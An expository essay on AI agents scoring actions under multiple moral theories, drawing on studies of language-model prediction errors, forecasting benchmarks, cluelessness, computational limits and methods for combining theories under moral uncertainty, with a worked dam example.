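In *Simulating human well-being with large language models*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) had four language models predict how satisfied 64,000 people in 64 countries were with their lives, on a ten-point scale, from details such as their income, health and employment. In an earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being—But Not Equally Everywhere*, the models were off by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average, compared with 1.37 for ordinary regressions. The regressions had an advantage, because the researchers fitted them to other people's answers in the same survey. The language models were also small, and much stronger ones have since been released, so the pattern of the errors is probably more informative than their size.

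The errors were largest for people who rated their lives 4 or lower, and larger in countries that contribute little to the text the models learn from. The models also underestimated the differences between countries. Average satisfaction by country, adjusted for personal characteristics, ranged from 2.1 points below the United States to 1.0 above it, but the models' predictions mostly stayed within half a point.

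How much an error in someone's predicted level of satisfaction matters depends on the moral theory. Suppose a program would raise someone from 3 to 4, but the model predicts a rise from 6 to 7. The total view counts a gain of 1 either way, so the error makes no difference. It does matter to a prioritarian, who gives the most weight to the least satisfied people, and the models predict their satisfaction worst. If the prioritarian values a life at level $w$ at $\sqrt{w}$, the real gain is 0.27 and the predicted gain is 0.20.

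All four models also predicted almost the same relationship between income and satisfaction everywhere, although satisfaction rises more steeply with income in less developed countries. An agent relying on them might underestimate how much a cash transfer would help there. It's hard to be sure, because the study compares satisfaction, a moral feature, between richer and poorer people but doesn't measure how giving poorer people money would change it.

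### What does an intervention change?

A model can predict outcomes accurately and still misjudge how much an action changes them. Suppose support for a policy is 68% without a campaign and 71% with it, and a model predicts 70% in both cases. Both predictions are within 2 points of the true values, but they imply that the campaign has no effect, when it actually raises support by 3 points.

In *When simulations look right but causal effects go wrong*, Li and Ji (2026) found this problem in real data. They had three small language models simulate 59,508 participants from 62 countries in an experiment on 11 ways of changing people's attitudes to climate change. Without special prompting, the models' average predictions for belief in climate change and support for climate policies were within 9 percentage points of the truth, but their predictions for environmental action were much worse. Their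 estimates of the interventions' effects, averaged over belief, policy support and action, were off by about 9 points, roughly twice the error of simple regressions.

Improving the descriptions didn't reliably improve the estimated effects. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the error in the effects by 34% to 43%, but showing them examples of similar people sometimes increased it greatly. For Claude 3 Haiku, the examples raised the error in the effects on action from 8.4 to 44.2 points. The accuracy of the descriptions also didn't show where the estimated effects would be accurate. Of the ten countries that GPT-4o-mini described best, only three were among the ten where it estimated effects best.

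The models' simulations also overstated how closely people's actions follow their opinions. The correlation between belief and action was 0.11 among the human participants, 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's simulations, and 0.75 when that model reasoned step by step. An agent with this bias would expect a persuasive campaign to change people's behavior when it had changed only their opinions. That is a serious error under most moral theories, which give more weight to what people do and what happens to them than to their stated opinions.

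The same gap between levels and effects appears in robotics. Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026), in *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, changed a simulated robot's action slightly and compared the predicted change in the result, $\hat\Delta$, with the true change, $\Delta$. Their measure of error is

$$\frac{\lVert\hat\Delta-\Delta\rVert}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

Gaggar and colleagues tested how well a world model predicts the effect of changing an action. If a harder push would move a cube 2 cm further and the model predicts 1 cm, the error is 0.5. A constant mistake about the cube's position doesn't affect this error, because it cancels when one prediction is subtracted from the other. They trained one version of the model on successful demonstrations and another on demonstrations with random noise added to the actions. Both predicted the state about equally well, but the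 version trained with noise was about 16% better at predicting the effects of changed actions when the robot pushed a cube, and 48% better when it inserted a peg. A model trained only on competent behavior has little evidence about what other actions would do. The test requires resetting the world to exactly the same state, so for now it works only in simulation, and it involves no moral features.

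*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the predictions that scoring needs, because it asks about the effect of an action, vaccination, on infection, which is at least close to a moral feature. Lee and colleagues simulated a disease spreading among 5,000 people and asked language models how many would be newly infected if 25%, 50% or 90% of the population received a vaccine. They replayed each scenario 1,000 times, so they knew the true probabilities.

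All 23 models in the main comparison did better than a baseline that ignored the vaccine, and more capable models generally made better forecasts. But when there was no vaccine, only 7 of 24 models beat a standard set of equations that tracks just the numbers of susceptible, infected and recovered people. Lee and colleagues used the lowest reasoning setting wherever they could choose, so the models might do better with more reasoning. On the other hand, real people may refuse the vaccine or take more risks after receiving it, which the simulated people don't do.

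A model may correctly predict the effects of some interventions but not others. For example, it could be right about vaccines and wrong about closing schools. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) follows the philosopher James Woodward on this point, and also in treating correct predictions under intervention as a stronger test of a model than reproducing data.

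### AI forecasters and professionals

AI is now nearly as good as the best human forecasters at answering ordinary questions about the future. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI bots on Metaculus, a forecasting platform. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie. They had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

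These questions are mostly about what will happen, while a scoring agent needs to know what would happen if it acted. Alexander (2026) illustrates the difference with an election in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. If the Democrats win, a bad economy may be more likely the following year, but that could be because a bad economy helped them win. The conditional forecast would be correct, but it wouldn't show whether voting for them harms the economy. An agent could try to separate cause from correlation by holding other causes fixed, but ten yes-or-no causes already give 1,024 combinations.

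Alexander also reports that, about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found AI significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones, and that experts still think AI is behind the best human forecasters on conditional questions. Lee and colleagues' results are consistent with this. In games of Freeciv, a strategy game about competing civilizations, they told models a fact about the future and asked for a new forecast. When the fact made a real difference, the models changed their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time, but often by the wrong amount. No model did better than a baseline that ignored the fact.

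Nearly tying with professional forecasters is also reassuring only if the professionals are accurate. Alexander notes that the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI has since solved one. Plans whose results depend on new technology may therefore be harder to score than the tournament results suggest.

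### How errors build up over a plan

A world model that is almost right about each step can be badly wrong about a long plan. There is a standard bound on how fast this can happen. Assume that the state contains everything relevant to what comes next, and that the model starts from the true state. Assume also that, for every state and action, the model's probability for any set of next states is within $\epsilon$ of the true one. Let $R_i$ be the difference between the highest and lowest values that theory $i$ gives to any possible future. For a fixed plan of $H$ steps, the error in the score is then at most

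$$|\hat S_i(a)-S_i(a)|\;\le\;R_i\,\big[1-(1-\epsilon)^H\big]\;\le\;R_i\,H\,\epsilon$$

To prove this, we run the model and the world side by side and match up their random events. As long as they have agreed so far, we can make them agree on the next step with probability at least $1-\epsilon$. They therefore agree on the whole future with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^H$. The values are equal if they agree and differ by at most $R_i$ otherwise.

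With 99% reliability per step, the chance of getting through 100 steps without an error is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Suppose the authority's model of the dam may be off by 1% in each of ten years, and that the dam either holds or fails. The bracket in the formula is then about 0.096. Under total wellbeing, the two results differ by 2,500, so the score of 1,250 could be off by up to 239, and the choice would still be to build. Under the loss-weighted function, the two results differ by 3,500, so the score of 150 could be off by up to 335, which is enough to reverse the choice. This kind of error can't affect the removals score.

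If the value of a future is a sum of yearly amounts, $R_i$ also grows with the length of the plan, so the bound grows roughly with the square of the number of years. But this is the worst case. Many errors don't affect anything morally important (the model may be wrong about which bus somebody catches), and others cancel out. The assumption that $\epsilon$ is small for every state and action is more doubtful, because a developer usually knows only the average error on situations like those in the training data, and a new plan may lead to different ones.

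In the simulations of Lee and colleagues, forecasts of quantities got worse with distance. In the epidemic with vaccination, the average error beyond what chance made unavoidable rose from 153 people on day 40 to 191 on day 60. In Freeciv, the corresponding measure more than doubled between 30 and 150 turns ahead. The models' forecast ranges were also too low. At 150 turns, the true value exceeded their 75th percentile 56% of the time, when it should have done so at most a quarter of the time.

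### When totals are easier to predict than details

Whether small errors matter later depends on whether the world amplifies them. Suppose a model makes a new error of at most $\epsilon$ in some quantity at each step, and each step multiplies existing errors by at most $L$. After $H$ steps the error is at most

$$\epsilon\,\frac{L^H-1}{L-1}$$

for any $L$ other than 1. If $\epsilon$ is 1 cm and $L$ is 0.9, the error never exceeds 10 cm, however long the plan. If $L$ is 1.1, it could reach 11.6 meters after 50 steps. A thermostat is like the first case, because it corrects deviations in temperature. The early spread of an epidemic is like the second, since one extra infection leads to several more.

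Totals can also be predictable when individual outcomes are not. Suppose each of 10,000 people has an independent 1% chance of going to hospital this year. Nobody can predict who will go, but there is about a 95% chance that the total will be between 80 and 120. The individual surprises mostly cancel, and the remaining error shrinks relative to the total as the population grows.

This works only if the surprises are mostly independent. Suppose an epidemic would raise everyone's risk from 0.5% to 1.5%, so that the expected number is about 50 without it and 150 with it. If the two cases are equally likely, the average forecast is still 100, but the actual number will almost never be close to 100. Adding more people doesn't help, because the epidemic would raise their risk too. Systematic errors don't cancel either. If a model overestimates everybody's gain from a policy by 10%, it overestimates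 the total by 10% too.

Moral theories differ in how far ahead an agent can apply them, because some depend on facts that are harder to predict. To apply the total view, an agent may need to predict only how many people will fall ill. To apply a theory about promises, the agent must predict whether Ann will keep her promise to Ben, and predictions about other promises can't offset an error about hers. The worst-off person's level is also harder to predict than the average, because a single unforeseen disaster can change it.

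### How wrong can a forecast be before the choice changes?

An agent doesn't need an accurate forecast if every plausible forecast leads to the same choice. Let $p$ be the probability that the dam fails. The scores of building are then

$$S_{\text{total}}=1500-2500p,\qquad S_{\text{loss}}=500-3500p,\qquad S_{\text{removals}}=-100$$

Total wellbeing favors building until the chance of failure reaches 60%. The loss-weighted function favors it only until that chance reaches one in seven, or about 14%, and the removals function never favors it.

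How much error in the estimated benefits is tolerable also depends on the value function. With a 10% chance of failure, building is better under total wellbeing as long as the 1,000 beneficiaries gain more than about 0.61 units each. Under the loss-weighted function the threshold is about 1.83 units, so overestimating a true gain of 1.8 as 2 would lead to the wrong choice.

A systematic bias can therefore favor one theory's recommendation over another's. Lee and colleagues found that all 24 models overestimated the probability of rare events in a city simulator. The events had an average probability of 1.5%, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. Suppose the dam's true chance of failure is 1.5% and a model's forecast is 15%. The loss-weighted score falls from about 448 to −25, so an agent using it wrongly rejects the dam. The total-wellbeing score falls from about 1,463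 to 1,125, so an agent using that score still builds. The earlier worry that training gives rare events too little weight was about models that predict step by step. Language models asked directly about rare events seem to have the opposite problem, at least in this study.

The value function also determines how much a better forecast is worth. Suppose the authority thinks the chance of failure is equally likely to be 0 or 20%, and a survey of the rock would reveal which. Under the loss-weighted function, building scores 500 in the first case and −200 in the second. With the survey, the authority would build only in the first case, for an average of 250. Without it, the authority would still build and would average 150, so the survey raises the expected score by 100. Under total wellbeing the authority would build whatever the survey found, and under the removals function it would never build,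 so the survey has no value under either.

### Consequences without end

These calculations stop when the dam holds or fails, but the effects of either outcome continue, as do the effects of much smaller acts. Greaves's example in *Cluelessness* is stopping to help an old lady across the road. This delays many other people by a few seconds, which changes who meets whom and which children people conceive. Those children will act differently from the ones who would otherwise have been born, and their actions will have effects for as long as there are people.

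The later effects do not all fade with time, since one of them may be that a different child is born. Greaves uses the mathematics of random walks to argue that the good and bad effects are also unlikely to cancel out. If each effect adds or subtracts 1 with equal probability, the average distance of the total from zero grows with the square root of the number of effects. After 10,000 effects it is about 80. The total is therefore likely to be much larger in magnitude than the good done by one walk across the road, and about as likely to be negative as positive. Greaves concludes that we can never be much more than 50% confident that one act will actually have better consequences than another.

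Scoring actions is still useful, because a score is an expected value. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the next century, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping does. If we give both stories the same probability, their contributions cancel, and the foreseeable benefit determines which action scores higher.

According to Greaves, the philosopher James Lenman objects that this reasoning relies on a false principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when we have no more reason to believe one than another. The principle can contradict itself. If we know nothing about a book's color, it seems to give "red" a probability of one half when the alternative is "not red", but a much lower one when we list all the colors. Greaves answers that only the unrestricted principle fails. People use limited versions in medical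 statistics and everyday reasoning, and cases with exact mirror-image stories are among the clearest uses of these versions. Her answer seems right for the old lady, even though nobody has worked out the general rule.

Greaves calls such cases simple cluelessness and thinks complex cluelessness is the serious problem. It arises when we have some reasons to expect one act to have better further effects than another, other reasons to expect worse ones, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that gives out bednets to prevent malaria. Saving children's lives also changes the size of the population for generations, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments are not symmetrical, so the principle of indifference doesn't give them equal weight. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the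 distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes.

One possible response is to use a range of probabilities. Suppose a donation does 10 units of direct good, and its later effects are worth either 40 or −40. If $q$ is the probability that they are good, the expected value is

$$10+40q-40(1-q)=80q-30$$

The expected value of donating is positive when $q$ is above 37.5%. If the evidence supports any value of $q$ from 30% to 70%, the expected value can be anywhere from −6 to 26. Greaves sets out several rules for such cases. A liberal rule permits an act unless some alternative is better under every probability in the range, so it permits both donating and not donating. A restrictive rule permits an act only if no alternative is better under any of them, so it permits neither. An agent using one fixed value of $q$ would get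 a definite answer, but it would depend on a choice that the evidence doesn't settle. Greaves doesn't rule out the skeptical view that a rational agent should just choose a value and act on it.

Cluelessness is worst for value functions that add up all effects over all time. It does not affect the −100 for the dam's forced removals, because the removals will happen soon and the authority itself will cause them. But Greaves points out that any plausible moral theory gives some weight to consequences, so the problem isn't confined to consequentialists.

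### Futures nobody has thought of

Giving a probability range still requires knowing what the possibilities are. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that we can't conceive of many of the futures that matter, and that this goes beyond ordinary uncertainty. Someone in 1900 estimating the long-term effects of a scientific discovery could not have assigned nuclear war a low probability, because they had not conceived of it.

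The scoring formula doesn't handle unknown futures well. Suppose the authority assigns a 5% probability to "something else". Under total wellbeing, the score of building is then $0.95\times1250+0.05v$, where $v$ is the average value of the unknown futures compared with not building. The score is negative if $v$ is below −23,750. A value that low is conceivable for effects that last for centuries, but nobody can estimate the value of a future without knowing what happens in it.

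*Unintended Consequences* (2026) models an agent in a similar position, one that knows its list of causal models may be incomplete. The agent can't assign a small probability to each missing model because it doesn't know which models are missing. An ordinary agent that learns from experience may abandon one set of beliefs after another without ever considering that the current set might also be incomplete.

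DiGiovanni concludes that someone who cares impartially about everybody should suspend judgment about which strategy has better consequences overall. One reply is that we should treat the unknown effects as canceling in expectation, because we don't know whether they are good or bad on balance. Defenders of the argument answer that discovering one unexpected effect would change what we expect of the others, so we can't assume that the good and bad possibilities are exactly symmetric. This answer shows that symmetry isn't guaranteed, but some departures from it may be too small to matter.

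Other critics compare the situation to chess, where a player who has no idea what a grandmaster would do can still have good reasons for a move, such as protecting the king. The comparison helps with familiar decisions, but it is limited because players know from millions of finished games that protecting the king tends to work, whereas nobody has ever seen the complete results of a donation.

*The Train to Arbitraryland* asks how well we must understand a problem before we can trust a best guess. It argues that we can't be totally clueless in every conceivable case, since we would have good reason not to press a button guaranteed to cause a catastrophe. That is convincing, but real choices rarely come with guarantees. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, report that a competition for replies to the argument drew 76 essays. The judges, who included DiGiovanni, gave first prize to Elliott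 Thornley but did not award the largest prize, worth up to $50,000, so the dispute remains open.

An agent with several value functions can suspend judgment under one of them and still get guidance from the others. It may have no idea whether the dam will be good for the world over a thousand years, but still know that building it requires forcing 100 people from their homes.

### Too many futures to compute

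Even an agent with a perfect model and a complete list of possibilities might not be able to find the best plan. Suppose a government can fund any combination of 30 projects, and their effects interact, as when a school is useful only if there is a road to it. There are $2^{30}-1$ combinations, more than a billion. Scoring them all at one per second would take 34 years, and each extra project would double the time. Stenseke (2023) introduces the same arithmetic in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* with a salad bar of 30 ingredients, some of which taste good separately but terrible together.

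Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, and P is the class of yes-or-no problems that meet this standard. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which one can check a proposed solution that quickly, and a problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. Most experts believe P ≠ NP, which would mean that no method solves any NP-hard problem quickly in every case.

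Stenseke applies these ideas to three families of moral theories. Consequentialism is hard to compute because there are many possible plans, causes have to be inferred, and the agent sees only part of a changing world. Rule-based ethics is hard because the agent has to deal with general rules, other agents' strategies, logic and the meanings of words, and virtue ethics is hard because of the number of examples an agent needs to learn good judgment. Most of the problems are intractable, especially if the agent has to satisfy the theory perfectly, and some are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve them. Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible, but finds advantages in combining rules with the evaluation of outcomes.

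In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published AI-found refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem about logical formulas, takes exponential time. These refutations do not undermine Stenseke's explanation of intractability, which relies on NP-hardness and P ≠ NP, an open conjecture that the refutations do not contradict. They do refute the common assumption that an NP-hard problem must take exponential time. But a problem can take less than exponential time and still be intractable. A running time of $2^{\sqrt n}$ is not exponential in $n$, but for $n=10{,}000$ it is still about $10^{30}$ steps.

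Some of the limits depend on neither conjecture. If the interactions between projects follow no pattern, and the government can learn the value of a combination only by scoring it, any combination it skips might be the best. In the worst case it has to score them all, even if P = NP. There are also undecidable problems, which no algorithm can solve in every case.

These limits concern finding the best plan, or an exact answer, in the worst case. Estimating one plan's score can be much easier if the model can simulate the plan, because the agent can sample futures at random and average their values. For the dam's loss-weighted score of 150, the typical error is about 105 with 100 samples and about 10 with 10,000. Rare disasters are still hard to account for this way, because 10,000 samples have only about a 1% chance of including a one-in-a-million event.

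An agent with limited time also faces what Kanwal and colleagues describe as a trade-off between breadth, the number of parties and relationships it models separately, and depth, the number of steps ahead it predicts. Suppose each step takes one operation per party and one per relationship. A model of 100 people who all affect each other then needs 5,050 operations per step, or 50,500 for ten steps. If the agent groups the people into ten households, each step needs only 55 operations, so it can predict 918 steps ahead with the same total, but it can no longer tell who is worst off within a household. Two agents with identical values and equal computing power could therefore recommend different plans because one modeled individuals and the other predicted further ahead.

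## How should scores under several value functions be combined?

An agent that has scored an action under several moral theories still has to decide whether to take it, however good its forecasts are. When the dam has a 10% chance of failure, building scores 1,250 on total wellbeing, 150 when losses count triple, and −100 when only forced removals count. Not building scores 0 on all three. Building scores higher than not building under two theories and lower under the third, so the authority needs a rule for deciding when the scores conflict.

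### Credence times score

The simplest rule is to follow the theory with the highest credence. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, show that this can give absurd results. Someone might have a credence of 2% in utilitarianism and 1% in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism, which differ slightly in how much extra weight they give to the badly off. If all 98 recommend dividing a resource equally and utilitarianism recommends dividing it unequally, this person would have to choose the unequal division, although they are 98% sure that it is wrong.

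Choosing the act that is most likely to be right avoids this problem, but it ignores how wrong an act might be. In another of the book's cases, Susan thinks chimpanzee welfare is as likely to matter as not. One option is permissible if chimpanzee welfare doesn't matter and extremely wrong if it does. Another is the reverse, and a third is slightly wrong either way. The third seems the sensible choice, even though Susan is certain it is wrong.

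MacAskill and colleagues' default is to maximize expected choiceworthiness. The choiceworthiness of an option under a theory is the strength of the reasons for choosing it if that theory is true. If we use the scores to measure choiceworthiness, and $c_i$ is the agent's credence in theory $i$, the agent picks the action with the highest

$$EC(a)=\sum_i c_i\,S_i(a)$$

Dewey's value learner combined its candidate utility functions in the same way. If the authority has a credence of 0.2 in total wellbeing, 0.2 in the loss-weighted view and 0.6 in the removals view, building scores 250 + 30 − 60 = 220. The authority should therefore build, even though it thinks the removals view, which opposes building, is probably true.

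The main argument for this rule is that it treats moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty. It makes sense to give moral claims probabilities between 0 and 1 even if moral truths are necessary. The thousandth digit of π is also necessary, but someone who hasn't worked it out should still pay up to 10 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it is a 7. MacAskill and colleagues add the case of Sophie, who is sure that it is wrong to eat persons but unsure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether her doubt concerns what chickens experience or what makes something a person. If moral and factual doubts required different rules, she might have to find out which kind she has before she could decide whether to eat chicken.

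### Theories have no common unit

The total of 220 adds units of wellbeing to numbers of removals. The removals function gives −1 for each removal, but −5 would produce the same ranking of all options and all gambles between them. With −5, building would score 250 + 30 − 300 = −20, and the authority should leave the valley alone. Multiplying a value function by a positive number therefore changes its weight in the sum without changing how it ranks options or gambles.

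Even closely related theories can lack a common unit. Suppose a drug would give Annie and Betty nine more years of life each. A utilitarian counts the years in each life, and a prioritarian counts their square root. If both women are 16, saving Betty as well as Annie adds 9 for the utilitarian and $\sqrt{25}-\sqrt{16}=1$ for the prioritarian. If we assume that saving one more person has the same value under both theories, one prioritarian unit equals nine utilitarian units. But if both women are 64, the prioritarian gain is $\sqrt{73}-\sqrt{64}$, or about 0.54, and the same assumption makes one prioritarian unit equal to about 16.5 utilitarian units.

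A choice of unit that seems neutral can also determine which theory prevails. If we scale total and average utilitarianism to have equal stakes in a world with one inhabitant, total utilitarianism determines nearly every real decision about population, because its stakes grow with the number of people. Average utilitarianism determines nearly every decision if we instead set the stakes equal in a world with $10^{100}$ inhabitants.

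### Scaling by range

The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed rescaling the theories so that the best available option has the same value under every theory, as does the worst. The dam authority has only two options, so the gap between them becomes 1 under each theory. Building now scores 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.2, which reverses the verdict.

With two options, this method amounts to a vote weighted by credence, because it discards how far apart their scores are. That makes it very sensitive to some factual errors. Suppose the credences are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the chance of failure rises from 10% to 15%.

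| Credences (total, loss-weighted, removals) | Chance of failure | Raw score of building | Scaled score of building |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 10% | 220 | −0.2 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 10% | 515 | 0.4 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 15% | 412.5 | −0.2 |

The loss-weighted score falls only from 150 to −25, but its scaled value falls from 1 to −1, which reverses the combined verdict. An error of five percentage points is not unusual, given how badly the language models in Lee and colleagues' simulations overestimated rare events. The raw score is much steadier, but it depends on the arbitrary unit for removals.

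The sudden reversal happens because the method rescales the theories separately for each decision. A designer can instead fix each theory's unit once, over a wide range of options. If the units are 500 for total wellbeing, 500 for the loss-weighted view and 100 for removals, building scores $0.4\times2.5+0.3\times0.3-0.3\times1=0.79$ when the chance of failure is 10%, and about 0.59 when it is 15%. A small factual error then changes the combined score only slightly, although it can still reverse a close decision.

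### Scaling by variance

MacAskill and colleagues recommend using the standard deviation as the unit. It measures how widely a theory's values spread around their mean $\mu_i$:

$$\tilde V_i(x)=\frac{V_i(x)-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

They reject equalizing the ranges because a range depends only on the best and worst options. In their example, a woman could save her family by lying to a murderer at the door. She has 1% credence in an absolute ban on lying and 99% in a form of utilitarianism. The worst option on the utilitarian scale is forcing 10 billion people to live in agony, and the best is saving 10 billion lives. Equalizing the ranges makes one lie as bad as the 10 billion lives of agony. Under this method, she shouldn't lie even if her credence in the ban is only 0.000001%.

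Equalizing variance gives the ban less influence because the ban sorts options into just two groups. If half the options have a value of 0 under the ban and half have a value of 1, the standard deviation is 0.5, so the range is 2 standard deviations. If 98% of options have a value of 0 under the utilitarian theory, 1% have −1 and 1% have 1, the standard deviation is about 0.14, so the range is about 14 standard deviations. After the standard deviations are equalized, the worst option under the utilitarian theory is therefore much worse than a lie.

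The more general argument is that theories with equal credence should have equal influence when no fact settles how they compare. A theory that gives every option the same value has no influence on the choice, so we can measure a theory's influence by its distance from the nearest such theory. If we treat the options' values as coordinates, this distance is proportional to the standard deviation of those values. MacAskill and colleagues also arrive at the standard deviation as the unit through voting power, by requiring that a tiny increase in the credence of any theory improves the expected decision by the same amount, as measured by that theory.

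But variance depends on how one counts the options. Suppose one theory gives four options the values 18, 16, 6 and 0, and a second gives them 10, 4, 4 and 22. Both sets of values have a variance of 54. If there are two equally good ways of carrying out the last option, and we count them separately, the variances become 59.2 and 66.2. The second theory then loses influence for no moral reason. MacAskill and colleagues solve this by giving each option a size, so that the two halves together count as much as the original. But someone has to assign the sizes, and for a planner with millions of possible plans that is a substantial decision.

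### Voting among theories

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) adapts these ideas to agents that make many choices in sequence. The paper's first method, Nash voting, gives each theory its own learning program with a fixed budget of votes. At each step, the programs vote for or against every action. The agent multiplies each program's votes by its credence in that program's theory and takes the action with the largest total.

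One test of Nash voting used a small grid with a runaway trolley. If the agent does nothing, the trolley hits $X$ people, and if it flips a switch, the trolley hits one other person. Utilitarianism counts everyone harmed, while the deontological theory counts only those harmed by the agent's own action. Nash voting always followed the theory with the higher credence, whatever $X$ was, because the program voting for each theory spent its whole budget of votes on its preferred action. When the agent faced two trolley problems in a row without knowing the stakes of the second, the programs saved some votes for the second if the first had low stakes.

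Nash voting is also bad at compromise. In another version, the agent can push a large man onto the track, which scores −1 under utilitarianism and −4 under deontology. Flipping the switch, which now harms two people, scores −2 and −1, and doing nothing scores $-X$ and 0. If $X$ is large and the credences are nearly equal, flipping the switch is an attractive compromise. But it isn't the best option under either theory, and Nash voting never chose it, apart from a few artifacts of training.

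Their other method, variance voting, estimates how well each action will turn out under each theory, given how the agent will behave later. It then divides each estimate by the theory's standard deviation, averaged over the states the agent encounters. This method chose the compromise and took the stakes into account, but adding an option that no theory recommends could change its choice. Ecoffet and Lehman showed this with a "doomsday" action that scored −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology.

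A simplified calculation for one decision, with ten people on the track, explains the effect. Utilitarianism favors the switch by 9 and deontology opposes it by 1. Without the doomsday action, the standard deviations are 4.5 and 0.5, so both theories have the same influence, and the agent flips the switch if its credence in utilitarianism is above 50%. With the doomsday action, the standard deviations are about 139 and 4.5, and the agent flips the switch only if that credence is above about 77%, even though it would never choose doomsday.

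Removing options that are worse under every theory would help here, but it isn't a general solution. Kenneth Arrow's theorem implies that, with three or more options, any deterministic voting rule that always respects unanimous preferences and ignores irrelevant options must let one voter decide everything.

Ecoffet and Lehman took the value functions as given. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, ask what would make a reward moral. They use "metanormative theory" to mean the study of concepts such as right, good and a reason, whereas writers on moral uncertainty use it to mean rules for combining moral theories. Knoks and Slavkovik argue that an agent with a single moral reward can represent only one kind of moral reason, and that having several rewards is better, but not if one always outranks another. For example, saving a drowning child matters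 more than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but in other situations a promise may matter more than someone's welfare.

Variance voting avoids a fixed ranking, because the theory that prevails can change with the stakes. It does less to meet Knoks and Slavkovik's other demand, that an agent explain its overall verdicts by the considerations for and against an action. A combined score of −0.2 doesn't explain why the authority should leave the valley alone, but the forced removal of 100 people might. An agent should therefore keep the moral features and each theory's score after it combines the scores.

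### Theories that handle risk differently

The methods so far give each theory a score that averages over possible futures, which is a poor fit for absolute rules. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) does not require averaging. In its "multi-moral" decision process, all theories share the same states, actions and probabilities, but each has its own judgment function, which extracts what matters from a step, and its own way of aggregating these judgments over uncertain futures. For utilitarianism, the judgment is a number and the aggregate is an expected total. For an absolute rule against theft, the judgment is yes or no, and the aggregate is yes if there is any chance of a theft.

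They apply this to an old dilemma. Hal is a diabetic who has lost his insulin through no fault of his own, and his next delivery is two hours away. In each hour without insulin, he has a 60% chance of dying. His neighbor Carla has some, but she hasn't given him permission to take it. If he steals it, there is a 60% chance that both survive, a 15% chance that only Hal dies, a 15% chance that only Carla dies, and a 10% chance that both die.

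If each death counts as −10, stealing has an expected utility of

$$0.6\times0+0.15\times(-10)+0.15\times(-10)+0.1\times(-20)=-5$$

If Hal waits both hours, he survives with probability $0.4^2=0.16$, so waiting has an expected utility of $0.84\times(-10)=-8.4$. Utilitarianism therefore favors stealing, while the absolute rule favors waiting. The people responsible for the system can rank one theory above the other, in which case the agent follows the higher-ranked theory. If they rank the theories equally, the agent uses hypothetical retrospection, a procedure from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson.

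The idea is to imagine looking back on a decision from each of its possible outcomes. Kolker and colleagues give the example of a company that can either develop a beauty product or research a drug with a 50% chance of saving lives. If it develops the beauty product, it may later regret missing the chance to save lives. If it chooses the drug and the research fails, it has nothing to regret, because it made a good decision with the information it had.

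More precisely, a theory gives a reason to regret an outcome of a plan if two things are true: another plan could have led to an outcome that is better under that theory, and the other plan was also better in prospect under the same theory. Kolker and colleagues call the probability of such outcomes, added up over the theories, the plan's non-acceptability. The agent chooses the plan with the lowest figure. If we count each theory at most once per outcome, Hal's three plans compare as follows:

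| Plan | Expected utility | Chance of regret under utilitarianism | Chance of regret under the rule | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steal at once | −5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wait an hour, then steal | −8 | 0.76 | 0.4 | 1.16 |
| Wait both hours | −8.4 | 0.84 | 0 | 0.84 |

Stealing at once always breaks the rule, but it gives no reason for regret under utilitarianism, even if Hal dies, because it was the best plan judged beforehand. Waiting both hours leads to regret under utilitarianism only if Hal dies, and it never breaks the rule, so it has the lowest non-acceptability.

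The calculation needs no common unit because it uses only whether one outcome or plan is better than another under the same theory, not how much better. The result would therefore be the same if each death counted as −1,000, or if the rule prohibited something trivial, such as walking on Carla's lawn to fetch the insulin. A method that avoids the need for a common unit this way has the same defect as giving each theory one vote.

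Kolker and colleagues' main experiment used a longer version, in which the delivery is 200 minutes away and Hal acts in steps of ten minutes. One theory counted only Hal's welfare and another only Carla's. With the two ranked equally, Hal chose to steal, with a non-acceptability of 0.109. When Carla's welfare ranked higher, he waited at home. Adding the absolute rule against theft, with the same rank as the welfare theories, raised the non-acceptability of stealing to 0.237 but didn't change the choice.

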